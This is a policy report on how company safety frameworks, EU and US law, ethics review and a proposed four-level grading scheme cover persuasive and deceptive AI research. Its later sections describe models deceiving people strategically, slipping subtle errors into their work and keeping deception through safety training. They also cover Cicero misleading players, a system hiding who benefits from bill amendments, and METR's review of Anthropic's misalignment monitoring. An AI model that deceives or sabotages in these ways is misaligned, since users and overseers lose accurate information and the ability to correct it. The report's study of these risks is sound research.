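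OpenAI said that it already forbids using its products to manipulate political views, and that it investigates misuse such as covert influence operations. It added that many of the problems need society-wide solutions, and that it supports laws on tracing the origin of AI-generated content. Such tracing might expose a fake photograph, but would probably do little to weaken a persuasive message.

OpenAI's formal reason was that persuasion did "not fit the criteria for inclusion". The company didn't say which of the five criteria persuasion failed. The last column of this table compares the criteria with the evidence from persuasion research.

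| Criterion | What OpenAI requires | How persuasion compares |
|---|---|---|
| Plausible | A path from the capability to severe harm | Mass fraud and election interference are possible paths |
| Measurable | Tests that closely track the potential for severe harm | Experiments measure changes of opinion, but not the damage that follows |
| Severe | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | Very hard to reach through fraud |
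| Net new | Impossible at that scale or cost with the tools of 2021 | Propaganda is old, but cheap conversations with millions of people are new |
| Instantaneous or irremediable | Harm that people feel at once or cannot remedy | Opinions mostly drift back, but an election result stands |

Severity is probably the main obstacle. Fraudsters who took an average of $100 from each conversation would need two billion conversations to steal $200 billion. Election interference fits the definition even less well, because it might kill nobody and have no obvious dollar value. OpenAI says it set a high threshold so that the worst dangers get the most attention. That aim is reasonable, but the definition excludes some of the harms that worry people most about persuasive AI, however well a model performs in a test.

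Fortune (2025) quoted Shyam Krishna of the research organisation RAND Europe, who thought OpenAI might now treat persuasion as a wider matter for society and regulators. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, welcomed the update overall but accused the company of "quietly reducing its safety commitments" through a different change, to the testing of customised models.

OpenAI returned to persuasion in May 2026 in a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company complies with new laws in California and the European Union. It lists "harmful manipulation", including election interference, as one of four systemic risks. It also sets a lower threshold for severe harm, which includes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from a single incident. OpenAI describes three tiers of capability for each of the other three risks but none for manipulation,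 where it says monitoring after release may work better than testing beforehand.

When OpenAI (2026) published this document, it said the older framework remained the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. It is now rewriting that framework too. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company decided to do so because its models were approaching or reaching the framework's critical thresholds. OpenAI's August statement about the rewrite covers security, monitoring and model behaviour, but not persuasion. The company does not appear to have published a replacement by early December.

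### Google's threshold for manipulation

In September 2025, five months after OpenAI dropped persuasion, Google DeepMind (2025) announced a "critical capability level" for harmful manipulation. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), published in April, appears to be the latest version of the rules. A model reaches the level if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior in identified high stakes contexts" and this could reasonably be expected to cause severe harm beyond what people could do without generative AI.

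Google tests for warning signs before a model reaches that level. If a model sets off an alert, the company assesses how close the model is to the level and prepares a response, which could include monitoring accounts or verifying users' identities. Before releasing a model that has reached the level, Google must write a safety case, a structured argument that the remaining risk is acceptable, and an internal body must approve it.

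The framework recommends protecting a highly manipulative model's weights against theft about as strongly as those of a model that could help with biological weapons or cyberattacks. It doesn't recommend stronger protection because manipulation does harm more slowly and society has other ways to defend itself. The finding that most changes of opinion fade within months gives this view some support, though fraud can do its harm within hours.

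Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025) reports that Google had developed new tests involving human participants. Google DeepMind (2026) connects the threshold to this work, which measures both efficacy (whether a model changes what people believe or do) and propensity (how often it tries manipulative techniques). The work included Akbulut and colleagues' experiments with Gemini 3 Pro, which measured only small-scale effects. The framework gives no figure for how large an effect would set off the alert, so an outsider with all the experimental results still couldn't tell whether Google had followed its own rule.

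The word "manipulative" may also make the threshold too narrow. The most persuasive models in AISI's experiments made a large number of factual claims, many of them wrong. Overwhelming people with plausible claims falls somewhere between manipulation and rational persuasion, so a test designed to find emotional pressure might miss it.

In the same update, Google added lower warning levels, for harm that is significant but not severe, to its rules on weapons and on loss of human control. It added none for manipulation, where much of the likely harm is at that level. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary on the update, says the rules are better overall but still rely on internal judgement with little accountability to outsiders.

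### Anthropic's approach

Anthropic (2026) listed a July version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) as current at the beginning of December. The policy's thresholds concern chemical and biological weapons, AI systems that might sabotage the organisations relying on them, and the automation of research. The policy treats manipulation as something a model might do on its own initiative, so a developer might need evidence that its models lack the propensity to "deceive, manipulate, or sabotage users". It leaves people who instruct a model to manipulate others, such as a fraudster targeting pensioners, to Anthropic's usage rules.

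Anthropic's policy covers only catastrophic risks, which the company describes as threats to human existence or the "fundamental destabilization of global systems". Mass manipulation of voters could conceivably destabilise a government, so the definition doesn't rule persuasion out. Anthropic says it wants to keep the policy focused on the catastrophic risks it considers most important.

The table compares the three companies' positions.

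| Company | Threshold for persuasion or manipulation | Main protection |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | None since April 2025 | Usage rules, and monitoring after release |
| Google | One exploratory level, without a published figure | Tests before release, then safeguards if a model reaches the level |
| Anthropic | None | Usage rules |

### Whether usage rules are enough

There is a good case for handling persuasion through usage rules. Most people who ask a chatbot for persuasive writing have an ordinary purpose, such as selling a bicycle or winning a grant. A company that blocked these requests would lose charities as well as fraudsters, whereas a usage rule can forbid fraud and still allow fundraising. Blocking is more practical for questions about making nerve gas, because hardly anyone has an honest reason to ask them and a refusal annoys few customers.

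Monitoring can also reveal signs of misuse that a laboratory test can't. A single request for money may look the same whether it comes from a charity or a gang, but an account that writes to thousands of strangers under hundreds of names is suspicious. Tests before release also predict harm poorly, because a chatbot that is persuasive in a test may rarely get the chance to persuade anyone, as in the eight-week experiment by Kalla and colleagues.

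But usage rules protect people only while the model stays on the company's servers. Even then, the company may see only a request to draft a message, while the fraud takes place on a messaging app. Users also lie, as the Zurich researchers did about consent.

Usage rules also don't require a company to measure how persuasive its next model is. OpenAI promises to measure a list of tracked categories for each major release. When it removed persuasion from that list, it said it would continue to study the subject, but outsiders could no longer count on a result with every new model. A bank could use such results when deciding whether to delay payments to unfamiliar accounts.

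Persuasion thresholds and usage rules can work together. When a model reaches a threshold, the company could be required to publish the size of the persuasive effect, keep the weights private, and check the identity of customers who run thousands of conversations, without having to block the skill. Google's list of possible safeguards already includes monitoring and identity checks, which are ways of enforcing usage rules and would be tightened once a model reached the threshold.

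### When a company can move the limit

A company can also drop a risk category when its models get close to the limit. OpenAI removed persuasion in April 2025, and by the following spring commercial models were more persuasive than champion debaters. The timing looks suspicious, and OpenAI's explanation doesn't settle the matter because it omits how close its models were to the old thresholds. With Astra, however, OpenAI kept the hacking threshold when a model reached it and accepted expensive delays, which counts in its favour.

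All three companies also allow themselves to respond to competitors. OpenAI may lower its safeguards if a rival releases a dangerous model without comparable ones, but it must announce the change, remain more protective than the rival, and not meaningfully increase the overall risk. Google may consider what other public models can do when deciding whether a release is acceptable. Since several companies' models are already very persuasive, each company could argue that one more persuasive model would make little difference.

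According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic originally committed to pause development if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place in time. It loosened that commitment in February 2026, when it separated what it would do alone from what it recommended for the whole industry, and said it could not commit to following the recommendations on its own. Anthropic argues that if careful developers stop while careless ones continue, the careless ones will set the pace and the world may be less safe.

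This is the "someone else will build it" defence, applied to a whole company. It is more convincing for a company than for a lone researcher, because a leading developer that stops may lose its influence over the others. Shevlane and Dafoe want each developer to ask what decision it wants the whole field to make. Anthropic answers that question in its recommendations, but promises to follow them only under certain conditions, including confidence that its competitors are doing the same. It thinks the best solution is for third parties to decide whether developers' safety arguments are good enough.

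### What METR's review added

In a review published on 20 October 2026, METR, an outside organisation that evaluates AI systems, examined part of Anthropic's assessment of itself, the *Risk Report* (2026). The review concerned misalignment, the danger that a model pursues aims its developers didn't intend, rather than persuasion. It looked at Anthropic's claim that, as of July, the risk of misalignment leading to a catastrophe was low.

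Anthropic argued that its models were unlikely to have strong covert capabilities and very unlikely to have severe misalignment that nobody had noticed. It also expected its safeguards to mitigate some of the remaining risks. The report includes a review of the argument by Claude, the company's own model.

METR's *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed, as a best guess, that the risk was low. But METR thought this was mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. That reassurance will weaken as the models improve. METR called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if one existed.

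METR also saw examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, which led METR to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Someone who read only the published report would therefore have thought too highly of the monitoring, even if every sentence in the report was true.

Anthropic deserves some credit for letting METR see material that made the company look worse. But METR can only publish its opinion, not delay a release, so its review falls short of external oversight. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced a similar experiment in November. METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire will examine the alignment, safeguards and monitoring of OpenAI's models, under rules that cover conflicts of interest and what the assessors may publish.

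A reviewer would have trouble checking models against the companies' own safety rules on persuasion. Anthropic has no persuasion threshold, and OpenAI has no persuasion tiers. Google has a threshold, so a reviewer with access to its internal documents could at least ask what result would trigger the alert.

### Dissent inside the companies

In September 2026 the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. According to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #81* (2026), he warned that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, personally estimated the risk of extinction within a decade at more than 10%, but judged current models to be low-risk.

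*OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) describes a Financial Times report that in July OpenAI had disbanded the team responsible for assessing catastrophic risks. OpenAI denied this and said the team still existed.

By early October David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also left, calling the company's culture "broken". OpenAI replied that it is strengthening its controls and slows down when needed (Digital Market Reports, *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns...*, 2026). The Astra pause supports the claim about slowing down.

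These departures don't show that either company broke its own rules, and neither was reported to be about persuasion. People who resign in protest may also be more worried than colleagues who stay. Robinson's criticism still deserves particular attention because outsiders rely largely on OpenAI's safety reports to judge whether the company has kept its promises.

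## What existing law and ethics review cover

European and American law already covers some persuasive and deceptive AI, and companies can't rewrite it as they can their own safety rules. Most of these legal rules take effect when someone releases a product or experiments on people, but a laboratory can train a deceptive model without doing either.

### The European ban on harmful manipulation

The European Union's AI Act regulates AI systems that people supply or use in the EU, and its Article 5 bans some practices outright. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, the original proposal mentioned only "subliminal" techniques, which work outside a person's awareness. The European Parliament pressed for manipulative and deceptive techniques to be added. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up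 copy of the Act, gives the current wording. In simplified form, the ban applies when:

1. someone places an AI system on the EU market, puts it into service or uses it;
2. the system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques;
3. the techniques are meant to make people decide something they otherwise wouldn't, by seriously impairing their ability to make an informed decision, or have that effect;
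4. the decision causes someone significant harm, or is reasonably likely to.

Authorities can fine a company up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

A fake charity's chatbot meets the first three conditions, but whether it meets the fourth, significant harm, depends partly on how much each donor loses. A donor who hands over their savings has clearly suffered significant harm. Losing a pound hardly counts as significant harm to one donor, but the ban also counts harm to a group of people.

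The European Commission, the EU's executive, explains how it reads the ban in its *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025). Deceptive techniques include presenting misleading information. The Commission notes that under EU consumer law, even accurate information can mislead if its presentation distorts a customer's decision. A fraudster who makes only true statements about a real charity could therefore still break the ban. An honest charity's chatbot would normally count as lawful persuasion, which is open about its aims and gives people accurate information so they can judge for themselves.

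In the Commission's view, a system can break the ban without anyone intending the deception, for example if it learned to deceive because deceiving improved its performance. But a chatbot that makes things up by mistake usually doesn't break it, provided its developer has warned users and added suitable safeguards. The models in AISI's 2025 experiments don't clearly fit either case, because their false claims seemed to be a side effect of making them more persuasive.

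The Commission also expects developers to guard against misuse they can reasonably foresee, including misuse of general-purpose chatbots. This is close to the duty that Forge and Uniacke describe. However, its guidelines are not binding, and the Commission wants authorities to interpret the bans narrowly because the fines are so high.

### The exemptions for research

Article 2 of the EU AI Act exempts AI systems and models developed and put into service solely for scientific research. It also exempts any research, testing or development before a system reaches the market or goes into service, but this exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions.

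A psychologist who builds a lying chatbot to study how volunteers respond could rely on the first exemption. A company developing a sales assistant could rely on the second until it released the product. The Commission gives similar examples in its guidelines and accepts that developers may experiment with techniques that would count as manipulative in a consumer product. Recital 25, part of the EU AI Act's explanatory introduction, says the exemptions exist because the law should support innovation and respect the freedom of science.

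Researchers who use a commercial chatbot have less protection, because under the same recital the Act still applies to systems that weren't made specifically for research. The fundraising researchers gave written instructions to a commercial model, so a European team that used the same method might not qualify for the first exemption. The ban probably still wouldn't apply, since losing part of a £1 bonus isn't significant harm.

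Exempt research should still follow recognised ethical standards and other EU law, such as data protection, but the Act creates no body to check the ethics of exempt projects. Starace and colleagues call the result a "necessary but unstructured space". That description fits projects without participants, but the others usually go before an ethics committee, although the Zurich committee's advice did not bind the Reddit researchers.

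The Act also exempts systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, so a European intelligence agency could build a propaganda chatbot without breaking the law.

### What changed in 2026

The EU amended the AI Act in July 2026 but did not change the manipulation ban or either research exemption. The amendment, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), added bans on AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of people without their consent. The new bans apply from 2 December 2026.

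The rules on forbidden images are more explicit about foreseeable misuse than the ban on manipulation. A developer can break them without intending to produce such images, if the images are a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible result of the system and the developer hasn't added adequate safeguards. Lawmakers could have written a similar rule for chatbots that defraud people, but for manipulation, only the Commission's guidelines spell out the duty to prevent foreseeable misuse. A rule on fraud would be harder to apply, because a fraudulent appeal may look exactly like an honest one, while a moderator can usually recognise a forbidden image.

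Even the new bans do not restrict research. According to the regulation's introduction, they should not stop developers from building the technical ability to generate images.

The manipulation ban has applied since February 2025, but the European Commission's AI Office and national authorities began enforcing it only on 2 August 2026, according to the Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). On the same day, the law began requiring chatbots to tell users that they are dealing with AI. Cicero's developers had recommended laws of this kind in 2022. Criminals who are already committing fraud probably won't obey these rules, though companies have reason to.

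### Manipulation in the code for general-purpose models

The Act has further rules for the most advanced general-purpose models. It presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations is one of these. Their developers must assess and reduce "systemic" risks, meaning large-scale harm that could spread through the EU. The *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) sets out one way to do this. It lists four risks that developers must always consider: harmful manipulation, weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control over AI.

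The code describes harmful manipulation as strategically distorting the behaviour or beliefs of large populations or of people who make high-stakes decisions. It mentions persuasion, deception and personalised targeting, and emphasises long conversations and influence that people can't reasonably detect. According to CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, developers must estimate how likely and how severe each risk is and decide whether it is acceptable. If it isn't, they must strengthen their precautions and repeat the process.

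The code closes part of the gap in the companies' own rules. Anthropic has no threshold for persuasion, and OpenAI dropped its persuasion category. A company that follows the code must assess manipulation for each of its most advanced models, even if it removes the subject from its own policy.

But the code doesn't set a limit on how persuasive a model can be. Each developer defines its own criteria for acceptable risk, so a company could measure a large effect and still judge it acceptable. The code is also optional. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), developers may show in other ways that they meet the Act's requirements. The code covers only the largest models, so it wouldn't apply to the small model that AISI trained to be about as persuasive as GPT-4o.

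### What American ethics boards should not consider

In the United States, the main regulation on research with people is the Common Rule, which many federal agencies share. HHS's *Protection of Human Subjects* (2021), the health department's version, applies to research that the department conducts or supports, and many universities follow it for other projects. Unless a study is exempt, an ethics review board must approve it before it begins. The board checks that researchers minimise risks to participants, choose them fairly and obtain informed consent, and it can demand changes or refuse approval.

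Some persuasion studies would be exempt, because the rule exempts brief, harmless behavioural experiments on adults who agree to take part. One of its examples is asking people to divide a small sum of money between themselves and someone else, and the fundraising experiment looks much like this. If researchers plan to deceive participants about the study, the exemption applies only if participants agree in advance to being deceived.

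A board that does review a study must count the importance of the knowledge gained as a benefit, but section 46.111(a)(2) excludes dual-use harm from the risks. Under the Justice Department's matching rule, as published in the eCFR, the government's online edition of its regulations, the board "should not consider possible long-range effects of applying knowledge gained in the research" as risks within its responsibility. A board reviewing a persuasive chatbot should therefore ignore the risk that fraudsters will copy it, even if the researchers predict this in their application.

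Under the exclusion, a board may count the importance of the knowledge in a study's favour but not the harm that the same knowledge could do. Some institutions correct this imbalance. The University of Nevada, Reno's *Assessing Reasonableness of Risks in Relation to Benefits*, for example, tells boards not to count long-range effects as benefits either. Under that policy, researchers couldn't justify a risky persuasion experiment by promising that it would one day protect elections.

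The regulation's example of a long-range effect is a study's possible influence on public policy, which suggests why officials included the clause in 1981. Without the clause, board members who support a welfare payment could block a study of whether the payment discourages people from working, for fear of what politicians would do with the answer. Officials were worried about such research at the time. The National Academies' *Tracing Changes in Regulatory Language* shows that in 1979 they proposed exempting some large studies of social and economic change from the rules.

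The clause was probably meant to keep politics out of ethics review, and it still does. A board that could reject research for its social effects might reject a study showing that one party's arguments are more persuasive than another's. Board members also tend to know more about consent forms than about fraud. SACHRP, a federal advisory committee, acknowledges concerns about "mission creep" but still wants boards to consider harm to people outside a study.

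These are good reasons for someone other than the ethics board to review dual-use risks. In biology, separate rules require this review as a condition of federal funding. Research on persuasive AI has no equivalent, so the risk of misuse may go unreviewed unless the ethics board asks about it.

### State laws on the largest AI developers

California, New York and Illinois regulate AI developers whether or not they experiment on people. The main duties apply to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train "frontier models", defined as models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the European threshold. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* reports that only a handful of models exceed the states' threshold, but analysts expect about 30 by 2027 and over 200 by 2030. The laws apply to developers anywhere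 in the world if people in those states can use their models.

| Law | In force from | Main duties of large developers |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | January 2026 | Publish a safety framework and a report on each new frontier model; tell the state about serious incidents |
| New York's RAISE Act | January 2027 | Similar duties, with a shorter deadline for reporting incidents |
| Illinois's SB 315 | January 2027 | Similar duties, and an independent audit every year from 2028 |

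Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) notes that neither of the other two states requires audits. The California and Illinois laws also protect employees who report dangers.

The published framework has to explain how the company manages "catastrophic risk". Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the three states' definitions as virtually identical. Under California's, a single incident must kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage or loss of property. The model must also contribute in one of these ways:

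- giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or doing something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it;
- escaping the control of its developer or user.

The definition doesn't mention persuasion or manipulation, but it does include theft by false pretences, a kind of fraud. A model that ran a fake charity on its own could therefore qualify if it took enough money. At $100 a victim, it would have to cheat more than ten million people, and a court would have to treat all those conversations as a single incident. If a gang supervised the model, that human oversight would probably put the fraud outside the definition. Changing an election's result would not qualify either, unless it led to deaths or property losses on that scale.

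A company may voluntarily add persuasion to its framework, which might give Illinois's auditors something to examine. Otherwise, the audits are unlikely to help, because an auditor can't check a limit the company never set.

### Stanford's review of harm to society

At Stanford University, researchers must go through the Ethics and Society Review that Michael Bernstein and his colleagues designed before they can receive certain grants. It works like this:

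1. Researchers applying for a grant describe how their project might harm society and what they would do about it.
2. The funder judges the proposal's scientific merit.
3. A panel of academics from several fields reads the statement. It can suggest changes or ask the researchers for more discussion.
4. The researchers receive the money only after they complete the process.

In its first year the panel reviewed 41 AI research proposals. Bernstein and his colleagues listed dual use among its most common concerns, along with harm to minority groups, unrepresentative data and failure to involve the people a project would affect. Of the researchers who answered a survey, 58% felt the review had influenced their project's design, and all were willing to go through it again.

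This is better evidence of an effect than exists for conference checklists, because the panel sees a project before work begins. But the researchers judged the influence themselves, and a project that gained one extra safeguard could count the same as one that changed direction. People whose funding depends on a review may also be reluctant to criticize it.

Stanford later extended the review to other grant programmes. It is still self-regulation, since Stanford academics assess their colleagues, but it has a real consequence. Its main limitation is that researchers funded elsewhere don't have to take part.

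### One project under every rule

Suppose a team at Stanford wants to train a deceptive negotiator. The team starts with a small model that anyone can download and has it bargain over used cars with other AI models. The model is rewarded for getting a good price, and gets a bonus whenever it deceives the other model about the lowest price it would accept. No people take part. The team wants to use the negotiator to build a lie detector, and plans to publish the method and the trained model for free.

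| Rule | Does it apply? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Stanford's review | Perhaps | Only if the team applies for a grant that requires it |
| Common Rule | No | The project has no human subjects |
| State laws | Probably not | The model is far below the computing threshold |
| EU AI Act, during training | No | Research before release is exempt |
| EU AI Act, after publication | Perhaps | It depends on how and why the team releases the model |
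| EU code of practice | No | It is for developers of the most advanced models |

Stanford's panel is the only body in the table that could ask about fraud before training starts. It might suggest that the team publish the detector but keep the negotiator private. If the team funds the work from another grant, none of these bodies has to approve it.

If the team recruited 200 paid volunteers to bargain with the model for small sums, the Common Rule could apply. An ethics board might find the study exempt, or might review it and require the team to explain the deception to the volunteers afterwards. Either way, the board should not count the risk that a dishonest car dealer will later use the model.

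The state laws could apply if the team started with a larger model. The Illinois General Assembly's *SB0315* counts the computing used for a model's original training and for any later changes a developer makes. The team might arguably become a frontier developer by adapting a downloaded model that was already above the threshold, even though it did only a tiny part of the training. The lawmakers were presumably thinking of companies that improve their own models.

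The hardest legal question arises when the team publishes the negotiator. Under the EU Act, a free model can be "on the market", but only if the supplier is acting in the course of a commercial activity. A university sharing files with other researchers may not meet that condition. Offering the model to businesses as well would look much more commercial, and an open-source licence would not exempt the model from the manipulation ban. Regulators would then have to show that the system was reasonably likely to cause significant harm. If the team answered that it had built the model to catch liars, regulators could point out that it had rewarded the model for lying.

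If a fraudster in France then uses the negotiator to cheat pensioners out of their savings, the EU ban and ordinary criminal law clearly apply to the fraudster. Unless the team released the model commercially, this may be the first time any of these rules has applied to the project, and by then anyone can have a copy of the model.

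## A proposal to grade deception research by risk

A university team could train a deceptive car negotiator without needing anyone's approval. To address this, Starace and two colleagues at the University of Idaho proposed in March 2026 that each project that creates a deceptive system be given a Deception Research Level (DRL) from 1 to 4, with more precautions at each higher level. They modelled the scheme on biosafety levels, which set how carefully laboratories must contain a germ.

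### How the grading works

A reviewer grades a project in three steps:

1. The reviewer checks whether the system deceives, by the definition from Ward and three co-authors. If it doesn't, the scheme doesn't apply.
2. The reviewer scores the project from 1 to 4 on five dimensions, considering what could happen if someone misused the work or released it without safeguards.
3. The highest of the five scores becomes the level.

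The first dimension is how many of five ethical principles the work could violate. The principles come from AI4People, an earlier framework for AI ethics. They are doing good, avoiding harm, autonomy, justice and "explicability", meaning that people can understand a system and hold someone responsible for it.

| Dimension | Score 1 | Score 2 | Score 3 | Score 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Principles implicated | None, or minimal | One or two, partly | Several | All five |
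| Severity | Inconvenience | Recoverable harm | Possibly lasting harm | Critical or cascading harm |
| Reversibility | Immediate | Takes effort | Difficult | Impossible |
| Scale | One person | Up to a small group | A community or platform | Society |
| Vulnerability | General public, no targeting | General public, in a limited setting | May affect vulnerable people | Exploits vulnerable people |

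A project's level is the highest of its five scores, max(*P*, *S*, *R*, *C*, *V*). A project that scores 1 on four dimensions and 3 on the fifth is level 3, even though its average is 1.4. Starace and colleagues chose this rule so that several low scores couldn't hide one serious danger. In borderline cases, reviewers can also ask whether the deception would work outside the laboratory. A program that can bluff only within the rules of a card game would get the lower level.

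Each level keeps the precautions of the levels below it and adds more:

| Level | Main precautions added |
|---|---|
| 1: minimal risk | Ethics committee approval, consent from any participants, a record of how the deception works, and a way of revealing it |
| 2: moderate risk | Isolated files with a log of who opens them, publications that leave out implementation details, and a discussion of dual use |
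| 3: high risk | Methods of detecting and countering the deception, a named person responsible, monitoring with a shutdown procedure, and outside review before publication |
| 4: maximum risk | Background checks, notice to the government, an independent security audit, redacted publication, and monitoring for misuse afterwards |

Even level 1 goes further than American law, which doesn't require an ethics board to approve a project without human participants. The main addition at level 3 is what Starace and colleagues call the dual-development mandate. It requires anyone who creates a deceptive capability to develop defences alongside it, and to publish those defences if they disclose the capability.

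The car negotiator would probably reach level 3, since the team plans to publish a trained model that anyone could use on thousands of buyers. The team's planned lie detector would help meet the mandate. But level 3 also requires researchers to be able to delete a model's weights from every authorised location, which the team couldn't do after releasing the model to the public. The scheme would therefore push the team to keep the negotiator private.

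### The case for building deceptive systems

Starace and colleagues argue that banning such research wouldn't prevent deceptive AI, because models already deceive without anyone designing them to. They cite tests by Alexander Meinke and colleagues in which models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta misled people strategically, for example by introducing subtle errors into their work. More recently, *DecepEval* (2026) tested nine leading models in 28 kinds of professional situation, with and without an inducement such as pressure or a reward. The inducements increased deception even among models that otherwise rarely deceived. Safety researchers have also trained models to deceive and found that standard safety training failed to remove the deception.

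They also argue that researchers need deceptive systems to study in order to build detectors, just as virologists need viruses to develop antiviral drugs. Two of them, Starace and Soule, had already built such a system. Their paper *Intentional Deception as Controllable Capability in LLM Agents* (2026) describes a character in a text-based role-playing game that works out what a player wants and then steers the player away from it. In 88.5% of its successful deceptions, the character used true statements with a misleading emphasis, so a fact-checker would have missed them. (The DRL proposal gives this figure as 95.8%.) The finding is useful to anyone designing a defence, but the players were AI programs, and people might react differently.

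In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) of Google DeepMind agree that examples are scarce, but they are less confident that building deceptive systems will supply the right ones. They say that testing a detector requires cases that people can confidently label as honest or deceptive. They compare some apparent deception to a dog that whines at the door as if it needs the toilet, then goes out to play. The dog may have learned that whining gets the door opened, without any idea of what its owner believes. A model trained to deceive may also have learned a reflex, and a detector that catches the reflex could miss a model that plans its deception. They still consider purpose-built models promising, but not sufficient on their own.

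The two parts of the argument also conflict. If ordinary models already deceive, researchers can study those models instead of building new ones. *DecepEval* does this, and so does *Beyond Prompt-Induced Lies* (Wu, Du and colleagues, 2026), which looks for deception in response to harmless requests. It notes that most studies induce deception by giving a model a hidden objective, which may not reflect how people use chatbots.

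Building a deceptive system is easier to justify when existing models can't provide the example a defender needs. The misleading game character is a reasonable case, because its designers knew what each player wanted and could measure how far it misled them. Researchers who make this argument should be able to say what they would learn from their system that they couldn't from an ordinary chatbot.

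### Two systems, graded

Starace and colleagues tried the scheme on eight published studies, two at each level. The table shows their scores for Cicero, Meta's Diplomacy-playing AI, and for Dogra and colleagues' system, which drafted amendments to bills while hiding which company would benefit.

| Dimension | Cicero | Bill amendments |
|---|---|---|
| Principles implicated | 2: players couldn't make fully informed decisions, and Cicero hid hostile plans | 4: the system compromises all five principles |
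| Severity | 2: players lost games and trusted the wrong ally | 3: the bills and companies are real, and the hidden benefits could be substantial |
| Reversibility | 2: the consequences end with the game | 4: undoing a law takes the full legislative process |
| Scale | 2: it played 82 people | 4: laws affect whole populations |
| Vulnerability | 2: players were members of a recreational league | 3: citizens rely on open lawmaking and lack the expertise to spot the trick |
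| **Level** | **2** | **4** |

Cicero qualifies as deceptive both because it let players believe it had peaceful intentions when it was planning an attack and because it let them believe it was human. Meta released Cicero's code for almost any use. Level 2 would have restricted that release by keeping sensitive methods out of public code.

Level 4 would have changed the bill-amendment project much more. The researchers would have had to notify the government, pass a security audit and remove critical details from their paper. Instead, they presented *Language Models can Subtly Deceive Without Lying* (Dogra, Pillutla and colleagues, 2025) openly at a major conference. They called for research on protecting people from such deception, and in an earlier version of the paper they promised to release their dataset. They defended the project as a way to measure an ability that language models already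 had.

### Would other reviewers give the same scores?

Starace and colleagues designed the scheme and also did all the grading. They acknowledge that other reviewers might score the same work differently, and they recommend a study to find out.

Some of the reviewers' scores are hard to reconcile. They judged Cicero mainly by what happened in its games, but the bill-amendment system by what could happen in a real legislature. Dogra and colleagues had tested that system only against other AI models, and no actual bill changed. If the reviewers had considered how a fraudster might use Cicero's method, they could have given it a severity score of 3.

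They explain the difference by how much work a wrongdoer would have to do to misuse each system. Cicero's method would need substantial rebuilding for use outside Diplomacy, while the other system already works with real legislation. This is a fair distinction, but real amendments also have to get past legislators, their staff and rival lobbyists, and an AI critic choosing from a short list of companies is a poor substitute for them.

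Other inconsistencies didn't affect the final levels but suggest that much depends on the reviewer. Cicero scored 2 for reversibility because its games reset, while two other game-playing programs scored 1 for the same reason. Starace and colleagues also describe Cicero's opponents as consenting players, although these people had agreed to play Diplomacy but hadn't agreed to take part in the experiment.

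The hardest case is the authors' own misleading game character, the only project they graded while its design could still change. They gave it 2 on every dimension. Yet they also wrote that its method "transfers directly to any persuasion context", and their own rules put a directly transferable and scalable method at level 3. They justified the lower grade by saying that the system itself would need substantial re-engineering to work outside the game. That may be right, but a level 3 grade would have required them to develop a detector. They therefore had a reason to prefer the lower grade, and an outside reviewer's judgment would have been more convincing.

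### What the scheme would miss

The scheme doesn't cover persuasion, because Starace and colleagues treat it as separate from deception. A program that bluffs at cards would need a grade, but the fundraising chatbot probably wouldn't, however much money it raised and however easily a fake charity could copy it. The UK AI Security Institute's project to make small models more persuasive probably wouldn't either, except perhaps for the part in which researchers told a model to make things up.

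A practical reason to exclude persuasion is that a scheme covering it might have to grade every attempt to make a chatbot explain things better. But persuasion is hard to distinguish from deception when a chatbot produces many facts and gets some wrong. The Zurich team's Reddit bots are easier to classify as deceptive, because they claimed to be people they weren't.

The scheme can also miss deception that nobody planned. Starace and colleagues acknowledge that it would not have flagged Cicero in advance, because Meta was trying to build an honest player. They also warn that a framework covering only deliberately deceptive systems "would miss this category of risk entirely". The scheme scores projects by what they can do, not by what researchers intend, but researchers' intentions still largely determine whether a project gets scored.

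A reviewer could have suspected a problem with Cicero anyway, because Facebook's negotiating bots had learned to deceive in 2017. The scheme would catch more cases if it also covered any system trained with rewards for winning a negotiation, and if researchers had to check for deception again once the system was working. Starace and colleagues intend people to use the scheme at several stages of a project, but they don't say who should start a new review.

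### The cost of using the highest score

Starace and colleagues defend the highest-score rule by pointing to a study that scored 3, 2, 2, 1 and 2. Averaging those scores gives 2, which would have led to the same precautions as for Cicero, even though the study involved a model that secretly put users at risk. They accept that the rule may sometimes grade work too strictly, but consider this safer than grading it too leniently.

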